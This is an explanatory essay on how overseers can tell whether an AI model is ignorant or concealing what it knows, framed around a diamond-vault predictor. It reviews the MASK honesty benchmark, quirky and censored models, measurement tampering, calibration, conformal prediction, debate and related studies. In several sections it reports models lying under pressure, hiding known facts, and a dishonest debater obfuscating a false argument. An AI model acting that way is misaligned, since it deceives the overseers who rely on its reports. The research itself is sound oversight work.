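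A planner can also look fewer steps ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a "safe horizon", within which one policy can't be better than another by more than a chosen amount in the model but worse by more than that amount in reality. If that amount is the largest reward available in a single step, the horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps, where δ is the model's largest error about the result of any one action. An error of 1 per cent allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.01 per cent allows 101. Because δ is the largest error rather than the average, a model that is completely wrong about even one action in one situation has a δ of 1 and a safe horizon of two steps.

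In the 10,000-plan example, searching less wouldn't help. If the planner picks at random from the plans that pass, a third of its choices will be unsafe whether it looks at 500 plans or all 10,000. The owner would need better candidates, such as small variations on plans that people already understand and trust. If half the candidates were safe, only about one in 200 of the plans that passed the same predictor would be unsafe. Limiting KL divergence works similarly, by keeping a language model close to its usual answers.

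Such limits give up some of the benefit of a powerful planner, which can find plans that people wouldn't have thought of. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that know exactly what their actions will do but pursue an imperfect objective. Under the paper's assumptions, unlimited capability leads to catastrophe, but limiting it by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A vault's owner would have to find the right amount for a predictor that can also be wrong about what its actions will do.

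## Can experiments tell an ignorant model from a concealing one?

When the vault's system wrongly reports that the diamond is safe, its developers need to know whether the predictor missed the theft or the reporter left it out. They can question the system and probe its activations, but even if they find nothing, the predictor may still have represented the theft in a way their methods couldn't detect.

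To tell an ignorant model from a concealing one, an experimenter has to know what the model knows, which nobody can check directly. Every experiment so far has therefore used a stand-in for that knowledge, such as what the model says when it has no reason to lie, or what researchers trained it to say. The choice of stand-in determines which failures the experiment can detect.

### What a model says without pressure

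*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's answers to neutral questions to identify what it believes. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 being 11.4 per cent. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in a neutral way, and add two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no fact. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

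In a separate conversation, a pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. For example, it might ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would like the poverty rate to be lower. Another language model then identifies the claim each response makes, and a program compares the statement with the belief to measure honesty and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

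If a model believes the rate was 9 per cent but writes 11.4, MASK records a lie, although the statement is true.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. The table shows some of their results as percentages. "Neither" covers evasive answers and cases where the model had no consistent belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
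| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). The honesty score is the percentage of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model can also score well by being evasive or ignorant. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 87 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73. But when the models had a belief and made a definite claim, Llama lied almost half the time and Claude lied 36 per cent of the time.

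Ren and colleagues checked for this problem. When they left out examples where a model had no belief, honesty still fell with scale, but less steeply. When they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie if any run produced one, the correlation between scale and honesty disappeared. In a forum post on *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they aren't confident that larger models are less honest, only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

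### Newer models on the same test

The best scores have risen a great deal since then. On Scale AI's leaderboard for the private examples of *MASK* (2025), the top honesty score had reached 96 per cent by September 2025. Size doesn't explain the ranking, since Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 per cent and the larger Claude Opus 4 scored 88, both using extended reasoning. The leaderboard also gives credit for evasion and missing beliefs, which together make up about 25 to 35 per cent of responses.

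Results from 2026 still vary widely. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of about 45 per cent for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta, and 88 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, reports tests of seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with training computation, and most of the new models followed the old downward trend in honesty. Two of the most accurate models, however, were much more honest than the trend predicted.

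*Smarter Models Lie Less*, a forum post, compares leaderboard scores with results on three tests of ability. All three correlations were positive, though one was too weak to distinguish from zero. Together, these results suggest that the relationship between capability and honesty depends on how developers train their models, and that the 2025 trend does not always hold.

Researchers can also make a model more honest without teaching it any new facts. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 54 to 81 per cent by adjusting the model's activations as it wrote. This suggests that ignorance did not cause all of the model's false statements.

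MASK gives good evidence of one kind of concealment. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt states the relevant fact, so the model can't be ignorant of it. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers agreed with their labels 84 per cent of the time. Some of these lies may be closer to obedience than deceit, since a minority of the prompts directly ask for the false position.

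But the method assumes that neutral questions get sincere answers. Suppose the vault's reporter is a human simulator, which reports what a person watching the screen would conclude. If someone asks it three times whether the diamond is there, it will answer "yes" each time, and again under pressure. MASK would score it as honest with an inaccurate belief, even if the predictor represented the theft in detail. The test detects models that change their answers under pressure, but it misses a model that conceals the same fact from everyone.

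### Errors that researchers train in

Another approach is to train a model to give false answers, so the researchers know when it is doing so. In an early example, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight small language models on each of 12 sets of questions (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for instance, they learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so the trained response was to reject 23 + 45 = 68 and accept 23 + 45 = 78.

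The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations, using only prompts that mentioned Alice. In those prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are usually the same, so a probe could learn to detect either one. The same ambiguity exists between the direct translator and the human simulator. Prompts that mention Bob show which one a probe learned to detect, because a probe that learned to predict the output will repeat Bob's mistakes.

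In the middle layers of the networks, the probes mostly continued to give the correct answer. In later layers, they sometimes followed Bob.

Mallen and colleagues measure a probe by the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. They then calculate how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts it recovers:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

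The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap.

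This measure is designed to exclude ignorance. The ceiling depends on how well the model does when it is trying to be right, so a probe can recover the whole gap and still be wrong whenever the model doesn't know the answer. On hard problems in modular addition, where the model adds two numbers and finds the remainder after dividing by 113, the ceiling was only 0.60. The best overall method recovered 73 per cent of the gap on these problems, but this corresponds to a score of about 0.57, so an overseer who relied on it would have done little better than guessing.

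Mallen and colleagues state the assumption openly, saying they want to study models that can answer truthfully but have been trained in a way that rewards something else. They also built a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's very reliably (0.95 on the same scale). This would warn an overseer that the model was reaching its answers in a different way. It wouldn't detect ordinary ignorance, because a model that doesn't know an answer in Alice's context isn't doing anything unusual.

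In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models to keep a secret, then asked a weaker model to work out the secret from a conversation. The weaker model did better when it also received information extracted from the fine-tuned model's internals. The same kind of information from the original model, which had never learned the secret, didn't help. This control rules out the possibility that the weaker model was just guessing well.

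### Scoring against the truth

A seemingly simpler test is to score a method on whether it correctly reports where the diamond is, which is mostly what an owner wants to know. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) used this test with a miniature SmartVault written in Python. The vault is a list containing an object called Diamond. Short pieces of code act as a robber and a protector, and three measurements then check how shiny the vault's shiniest object is, how hard its hardest object is, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents.

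In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. Other code has altered the vault so that it always reports maximum shine and prints "Diamond". All three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

A language model learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. The researchers then try to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. In some simple cases they know that nobody tampered with the measurements, but for the rest they have only the measurements themselves. The detector's score is the chance that it rates a real success above a fake one.

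One of the better techniques makes use of failed tampering. If the vault reports high shine but the word "Diamond" is missing, something odd has probably happened. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such inconsistent cases, in the hope that it would also react when the tampering was complete. On the diamond problems, this and three other techniques beat the simple baselines. (Roger and colleagues describe the results as close to the best possible score in one place and as well short of it in another.)

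A detector may score badly because the model doesn't represent what happened to the diamond, or because the technique fails to extract that information. Roger and colleagues compare each technique with a detector trained on the true labels. This shows whether a detector can learn the answer at all. It doesn't establish that the original model already represented the answer, because training on true labels can produce a detector for something the model had never needed to represent.

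Another of the four datasets, which asks whether a computer program is correct, shows how ignorance can lower the scores. One faulty program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. The models were poor at predicting both test results and correctness, so better elicitation could not have helped much. Roger and colleagues give these poor predictions as the main reason every technique scored badly.

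Two of the datasets used GPT-4's answers as the correct ones. For example, GPT-4 judged whether an AI in a story would really reach its profit target or only make it look that way. If GPT-4 misread the story, a detector that got it right would lose points.

### Knowing an answer without producing it

A model can also fail to give a correct answer without concealing anything. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. For each question, they collect plausible answers and consider every pair made up of one correct answer and one incorrect answer:

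*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher) / (all such pairs).

They calculate *K* for external knowledge from rankings based on the model's output probabilities, including the probability that it calls a proposed answer true. For internal knowledge, they use a probe trained to predict from the activations whether an answer is correct. If the internal score is higher, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

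One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent. The researchers paired each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The model's probabilities for generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probabilities for calling each answer true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

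Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with about 1,700 questions on facts that are hard to guess, such as the name of someone's spouse. On average, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40 per cent, but the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. For 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

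Asking a model repeatedly is therefore a poor way to show that it doesn't know the answer. But the models failed to produce any correct answer for 56 per cent of the questions, and for most of these, about 47 per cent of the total, the probe didn't rank the correct answer first either. The models may never have learned those facts, or a better probe might have found them. Gekhman and colleagues didn't try to find the best probe, because they needed only one successful probe to show that hidden knowledge exists.

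The measure *K* also doesn't distinguish mistaken beliefs from partial knowledge. Suppose a question has one correct answer and ten incorrect ones, and a model is certain of an incorrect answer but ranks the correct one second. Its *K* is 0.9, which looks like near-perfect knowledge, while a model that ranked the answers at random would average 0.5. Yet the first model would confidently mislead an overseer, whereas the second might indicate that it was guessing.

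As noted earlier, any probe trained on correct labels may also not find what the model believes. There is good evidence that the activations contain information that could help answer these questions, but weaker evidence that the models knew the answers in the ordinary sense.

### Models with something to hide

The planted errors in quirky models may be easier to find than concealment that develops in ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied models whose developers trained them to censor political topics. Chinese open-weight models often refuse to answer or say false things when asked about the treatment of Uyghurs or the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, which the researchers take as evidence that the models know the facts.

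The researchers tried to get two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to state facts about topics on which the models are censored. They had a language model generate 960 questions, chose the 100 that one of the Qwen3 models answered least accurately, and kept 90 for the test. They also compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include. These facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, which has roughly similar ability but isn't censored on those topics, and another model checked them.

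Placing 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions earlier in the conversation helped. So did dropping the usual chat format and having the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3 model on examples of honesty unrelated to China helped most. The model attempted each question ten times, and the share of facts it stated correctly more often than it contradicted them rose from 26 to 73 per cent. The training data didn't contain these facts, so the model must have known them already.

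This is strong evidence of concealment, and some of the methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. However, none of the methods eliminated false answers. The smaller Qwen3 model still didn't give the other 27 per cent of the facts, and the experiment can't show how many of those it knew. GPT-4.1-mini knew them, but another model with similar ability may have learned different facts.

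Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to check their own answers. When they presented an answer as if another model had written it, the models were almost as good as GPT-4.1-mini at spotting falsehoods. Asking for a direct confession worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. This kind of check works only if the model knows its answer is false, because a model that sincerely believed the answer would approve it no matter who seemed to have written it.

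### An experiment with delayed answers

All these experiments use questions that somebody can already answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that where human experts struggle, researchers have nothing to score the results against. They describe a compromise called sandwiching, in which researchers may use only non-experts to draw out a model's knowledge, and experts then grade the result. If the answers will become known later, researchers can do something similar without experts who know more than the model.

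Suppose a laboratory is about to measure how strongly 1,000 new compounds bind to a protein. The results will fall into ten equally common bands, and chemists can't predict them well. A predictor trained on earlier measurements might do better. But if developers trained its reporter on the chemists' estimates, the reporter may have learned to output what a chemist would estimate.

Before the laboratory measures anything, the researchers would record the reporter's ordinary answers. They would also record the answers from their best elicitation method, the model's confidence in each, and whether it would bet on it. When the results arrived, they could compare the two sets of answers with each other and with the truth.

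Suppose a model's ordinary answers are wrong for 400 compounds, and its elicited answers are right for 160 of those. The model was not necessarily concealing 160 answers and ignorant of the other 240, because it may have guessed some of the 160 correctly and known some of the 240 that the method failed to elicit.

To estimate both errors, the researchers could make two more versions of the model using a separate batch of compounds. They would teach one version the measured results, then train it to keep giving the chemists' estimates. The other version would receive only the second kind of training. Suppose the elicitation method gets the right answer for 90 per cent of the compounds from the version that knows the results, and for 10 per cent from the version that doesn't. If *N* is the number of answers that the original model was concealing, then

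0.9*N* + 0.1(400 − *N*) = 160,

so *N* = 150. The model would have been concealing about 150 answers and would not have known the other 250. Of the 240 elicited answers that were still wrong, only about 15 would be cases of concealment that the method missed. The recorded confidence and bets would then help separate firm false beliefs from guesses among the rest.

The estimate depends on whether real concealment is as easy to detect as the concealment the researchers trained in. If the method recovers only half of what the original model conceals, the same results imply that *N* is 300, and most of the wrong answers would then come from the reporter rather than the predictor. Researchers could also test the method on censored models, but they would first need an independent way to find out which facts those models had learned.

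## What would an overseer have to establish about a model's accuracy?

Even if experiments showed exactly how often the vault's reporter conceals something, the owner would still need to know how often its honest answers are false. An answer can be false only if it differs from what the model believes or if the belief itself is false. Therefore

P(false answer) ≤ P(answer differs from belief) + P(belief is false).

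If 5 per cent of the predictor's beliefs are false and the reporter misreports 1 per cent of all the predictor's beliefs, at most 6 per cent of the answers are false. On yes-or-no questions, the rate could be as low as 4 per cent, because a reporter that contradicts a false belief gives a true answer. Perfect elicitation would still leave 5 per cent of the answers false. Reducing misreporting from 1 to 0.1 per cent lowers the maximum only from 6 to 5.1 per cent, while halving the false beliefs lowers it to 3.5 per cent.

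Both rates must hold for the questions and plans that arise. In the earlier example with 10,000 plans, the predictor was wrong about 0.5 per cent of all plans but about a third of those it passed. An owner who used 0.5 per cent in the budget would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than 60. Reporting failures can cluster in the same way, since a human simulator answers correctly on ordinary nights but fails when somebody has tampered with the camera.

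When an answer is difficult but not impossible to check, the owner can audit a random sample. Suppose a jeweler inspects the pedestal on 300 nights, picked at random from those on which the system answered "safe", and finds a diamond every time. If at least 1 per cent of such answers were false, 300 clean inspections in a row would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, so the owner can be fairly confident that the rate of false answers is below 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean inspections. An audit covers both terms of the budget at once, but only for questions a jeweler can answer, and only while thieves and plans stay much as they were during the audit.

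For everything else, the owner needs an accuracy guarantee that doesn't depend on checking the answers. This guarantee is a justified bound on how often, or in which situations, the model's beliefs are false.

### Evidence that settles the question

The sensors are one possible basis for judging the model's accuracy. Friedl and colleagues' theorem requires observations that determine the answer. Engineers can investigate whether this condition holds by studying the building and its instruments, without understanding the predictor.

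For example, the engineers could put a scale under the pedestal. An ordinary glass copy of the same size weighs nearly 30 per cent less than a diamond, so the scale would distinguish the two even if they look identical on camera. A thief could then use lead glass, which can be as dense as diamond, and the engineers could add a sensor that measures how well the stone conducts heat. Each addition rules out substitutions that somebody has thought of.

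Even when the sensors don't settle the question, this kind of analysis shows how much a better predictor could help. Suppose that on 2 per cent of nights a fake is on the pedestal and every reading is normal. A predictor that believes the diamond is safe whenever the readings are normal will be wrong on those nights, however capable it is. If the owner finds that its beliefs are false on 5 per cent of nights, a better model could remove at most 3 of those percentage points, and removing the other 2 would require better sensors.

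A predictor with sufficient evidence may still use it poorly, and nobody can yet calculate the theorem's regret threshold for a real building. The analysis also assumes that the instruments work as designed, but a thief who controls the scale's wiring can make it show any weight.

### Calibrated probabilities

If the evidence leaves some doubt, the overseer can at least ask for calibrated probabilities, so that claims made at 70 per cent are true about 70 per cent of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses rain forecasts to distinguish calibration from a weaker requirement, under which only the average forecast has to match the share of rainy days.

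Developers can encourage honest probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a penalty that a forecaster expects to minimize by stating its actual probability. The Brier score is the best-known example. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a predictor gives the diamond an 80 per cent chance of being in the vault. If it reports *q*, its expected penalty is

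0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*².

In this example, a model thinks a statement is 80% likely to be true, and developers penalize it by the square of the gap between the probability it reports and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The expected penalty is 0.16 if the model reports 0.8, 0.20 if it reports 1, and 0.25 if it reports 0.5. If developers used the gap itself instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.32 for honestly reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for reporting 1, so training would reward exaggeration.

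To calculate any of these scores, somebody must eventually learn the outcomes. Developers can use forecasts that resolve later, such as what next month's inspection will find. Testing very confident claims well requires a large sample. If the model is well calibrated, about ten of 1,000 claims made at 99 per cent confidence should turn out false, and 25 would be strong evidence of overconfidence. To distinguish 99.9 from 99.8 per cent, testers would need roughly 10,000 resolved claims.

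The claims whose outcomes become known may also be a biased sample. If half of all swaps never come to light, a predictor that gives each night a 1 per cent chance of a swap will look well calibrated even though the actual rate is 2 per cent.

An overseer would also have to measure calibration on the version of the model in use. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, an older model, on multiple-choice questions. Its probabilities were well calibrated after it learned to predict text, but reinforcement learning made them less so.

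A calibrated model can still provide very little information. If one vault in 100 contains a fake, a predictor that gives every vault a 99 per cent chance of holding a real diamond is calibrated but never detects a theft.

### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a guarantee without assuming that the model is accurate. Unlike the cautious Bayesian bound, it doesn't require a prior or assume that one of the theories considered is true.

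Suppose developers have 99 past cases with known answers. For each, they calculate a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct answer, so a high score means the model did badly. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as a cutoff. If that is 0.85, then for a new case they list every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The list will contain the correct answer at least 90 per cent of the time. In general, with *n* past cases, the cutoff is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up, and

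P(correct answer is on the list) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its lists will be long. An owner who gets the list "diamond, glass" every night learns only that the system can't distinguish the two.

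The guarantee holds on average across cases. If one vault in 20 contains a perfect fake, the list can omit "glass" for every such vault and still include the correct answer for 90 per cent of all vaults.

It also requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change the probability of the data. Changing the model can violate this even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) describes how changing the procedure that generates a model's scores breaks the match between the past cases and the new ones.

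A planner also breaks the assumption that new cases are drawn the same way as past ones, because it picks plans by their forecasts. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) adapts the method to settings where a model's predictions determine its next inputs, as when researchers use a model to choose which proteins to make. The adapted method weights the past cases. If the planner is ten times as likely as the original testers to propose a certain kind of plan, each past plan of that kind counts ten times as much. In *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022), this worked nearly as well with estimated weights as with exact ones. According to the same paper, the mismatch grows as one optimizes harder. If almost no past plan resembles the proposed one, the corrected list has to include every answer, which makes it valid but of little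 use. And if the people who labelled the past cases mistook glass for diamond, the guarantee covers the labels they would give, which may be wrong.

### Declining to answer

A system could also answer only when it is sure, but many models don't do this. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

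"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some of these errors to the training data. No pattern connects people with their birthdays, so a model can't work out a date it hasn't seen. The number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the data indicates how many don't appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts appear once, we should expect a model that has only been trained to predict text to be wrong on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. Better methods can fix other errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a reasoning model from the same company spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The hardest questions about the vault seem more like the birthdays, since reasoning can't reveal a theft that left no trace.

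A model that lacks the information to answer a question can say that it doesn't know instead of giving a false answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that evaluations discourage this, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target *t*, with one point for a correct answer, none for declining, and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. The one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience corresponds to a target of 0.5. For a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

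Declining questions can greatly reduce the second term of the error budget. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent sure of its answers to 800 questions and 79 per cent sure of its answers to another 200, and both figures are calibrated. It will have about 8 false beliefs in the first group and 42 in the second, or 5 per cent overall. With a target of 0.9, it declines the 200, and only 1 per cent of its remaining answers express a false belief. But if all 50 false beliefs are about perfect fakes that the predictor is 97 per cent sure are diamonds, it will decline none of those questions.

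Abstention therefore depends on calibration, and it doesn't prevent mistakes that the training data repeat. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free data in their proofs and note that real data will make matters worse. The framework behind the birthday result, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala developed earlier, defines hallucination without reference to truth. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in that framework only if it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain, so a mistake that Wikipedia repeats counts as a fact.

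### Grounds for deferring to a model

An owner who has the predictor's honest probability must still decide whether to adopt it. Philosophers have studied the same question about experts. The traditional answer, a principle called Reflection, is that you should adopt an expert's probabilities once you learn them.

Reflection fails if experts doubt that they are the experts. Suppose the owner has two predictors and wants to defer to the more accurate one, but doesn't know which it is. The first predictor gives itself an 80 per cent chance of being the more accurate. If the owner supposes that it is, Reflection requires the owner to adopt all its probabilities, including the 80 per cent, even though under that supposition the owner should be certain that the first predictor is the more accurate.

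Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose a different test. You defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you would rather have the expert's probabilities settle it than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*,

for every quantity *X* and every number *t*, where E is your own expectation. If you learn that the expert's estimate is high, yours should be at least as high. It is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy, such as the Brier score.

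The test excludes some experts that a popular repair of Reflection allows. Under the repair, you adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that it *is* the expert. Dorst and colleagues imagine an expert that always gives only a 20 per cent probability to whichever of two possibilities is actual. In their example, learning that it is the expert would also reveal the actual possibility, so this expert satisfies the repaired principle, even though anyone who let it place their bets would lose every time.

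For the vault, the condition shows how much accuracy a decision requires. Suppose the owner thinks that when the predictor reports a 99 per cent chance that the diamond is there, it is there 97 per cent of the time. Skipping the jeweler's visit saves $1,000 if all is well and costs $49,000 if a thief gets another day's head start, so skipping is worthwhile only above 98 per cent. It gains $500 on average if the predictor's figure is right but loses $500 if the owner's is, so the owner can't reasonably defer to the predictor. If a missed theft cost only $9,000 more than a visit, skipping would be worthwhile above 90 per cent. Both figures are above that, so the owner could reasonably defer.

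Deference can also be limited to particular subjects. The essay *local trust* applies the theory to experts on particular questions. In one of its examples, you would rather use a forecaster's probability of rain than your own, even though you think her forecasts of 75 per cent should be 70. You would do even better to learn her forecast and then correct it. An overseer with a record of a predictor's past errors is in much the same position.

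Planning is a severe test of trust. An owner who meets the condition for decisions about plans should be willing to carry out whichever plan the predictor rates highest on any list. An owner who expects a long search to select a plan worse than leaving the vault alone, because the predictor badly overrates it, doesn't trust the predictor in this sense.

Dorst and colleagues show what condition the owner's opinions must meet for the owner to defer to the predictor, but their results don't provide evidence for those opinions. An owner who has wrongly concluded that the predictor is excellent will also meet the condition.

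### Proofs that a machine can check

For some claims, it doesn't matter what the model believes. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small core program checks every step of a proof. If the program accepts an AI system's proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, even if the system was guessing or trying to deceive. People don't need to follow the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

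An overseer who relies on a formal proof needs to know what it proves. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) emphasizes that such a proof guarantees correctness only relative to its specification. Engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, had to revise their specifications repeatedly to match the behavior they wanted.

Small differences in a formal statement can change its meaning completely. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. The faithful version adds that the set isn't empty. The second omits this condition and is false, because an empty set has no point where a maximum could occur. The third is true but trivial, because it requires only that for each point *y* there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large, and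 choosing *x* = *y* always works. Lean would accept that proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name would think it had established something deeper. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists other errors in automatic translation, including dropped assumptions and reversed implications.

*LeanSide* (2026) measured how often this happens in a system that translates students' mathematical arguments into Lean and checks them. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so incorrect steps were mistranslated about eleven times as often. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions didn't match. The formal version wouldn't compile with the slip in it, so the system revised it until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake. An overseer has the same worry about a model's reasoning, because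 the translation could repair a faulty argument and the check would then certify an argument the model never made.

A proof could establish that the vault's control software never opens the hatch without two keys. To prove that the object on the pedestal is a diamond, though, the developers would have to assume a formal model of the building, and the conclusion would be only as reliable as that model.

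### Agreement among models

An owner might instead ask several models and trust the answers they agree on. As with the vault's second predictor, this works well only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random picks.

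Models from the same company or with the same underlying design tended to agree more in their errors, but using models from different companies didn't prevent shared errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. As models become more accurate, their agreement may therefore become weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

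Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is true if the models tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model answers 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent. They give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 per cent, so about 2 per cent of the answers they agree on are false. Now suppose they tend to miss the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12 per cent, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. Both are then right on 72 per cent of questions and they give the same wrong answer on 7.2 per cent, so about 9 per cent of the answers they agree on are false.

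Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and found that this overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the key contained the same mistake. Stronger models also lost marks for correct answers where the key was wrong. An overseer who uses an older model to certify a newer one should expect both problems.

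### Debate

Debate is meant to make a second model more useful by rewarding it for finding faults. In the form that Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, one AI system answers a question and another disputes the answer. The two systems break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a person can judge without understanding the whole argument.

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater exploits this by breaking an easy question into hard pieces. Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both sides that the number has factors, but finding them could take longer than anybody has. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which.

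Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
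4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. After the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same amount. If one of five subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a 0.2 probability of being false. The prover will usually pick a true subclaim, so the estimator is off by only 0.2. If the prover does this again in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.04. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

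The estimator can doubt true arguments in the same way, so an honest prover needs an argument that survives small doubts, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. For example, if two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and a sixth of all studies are flawed, the majority still stands. An argument has stability ρ if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The value of ρ is 4 for the drug studies and 100 for a proof with 100 steps that must all hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for the rest.

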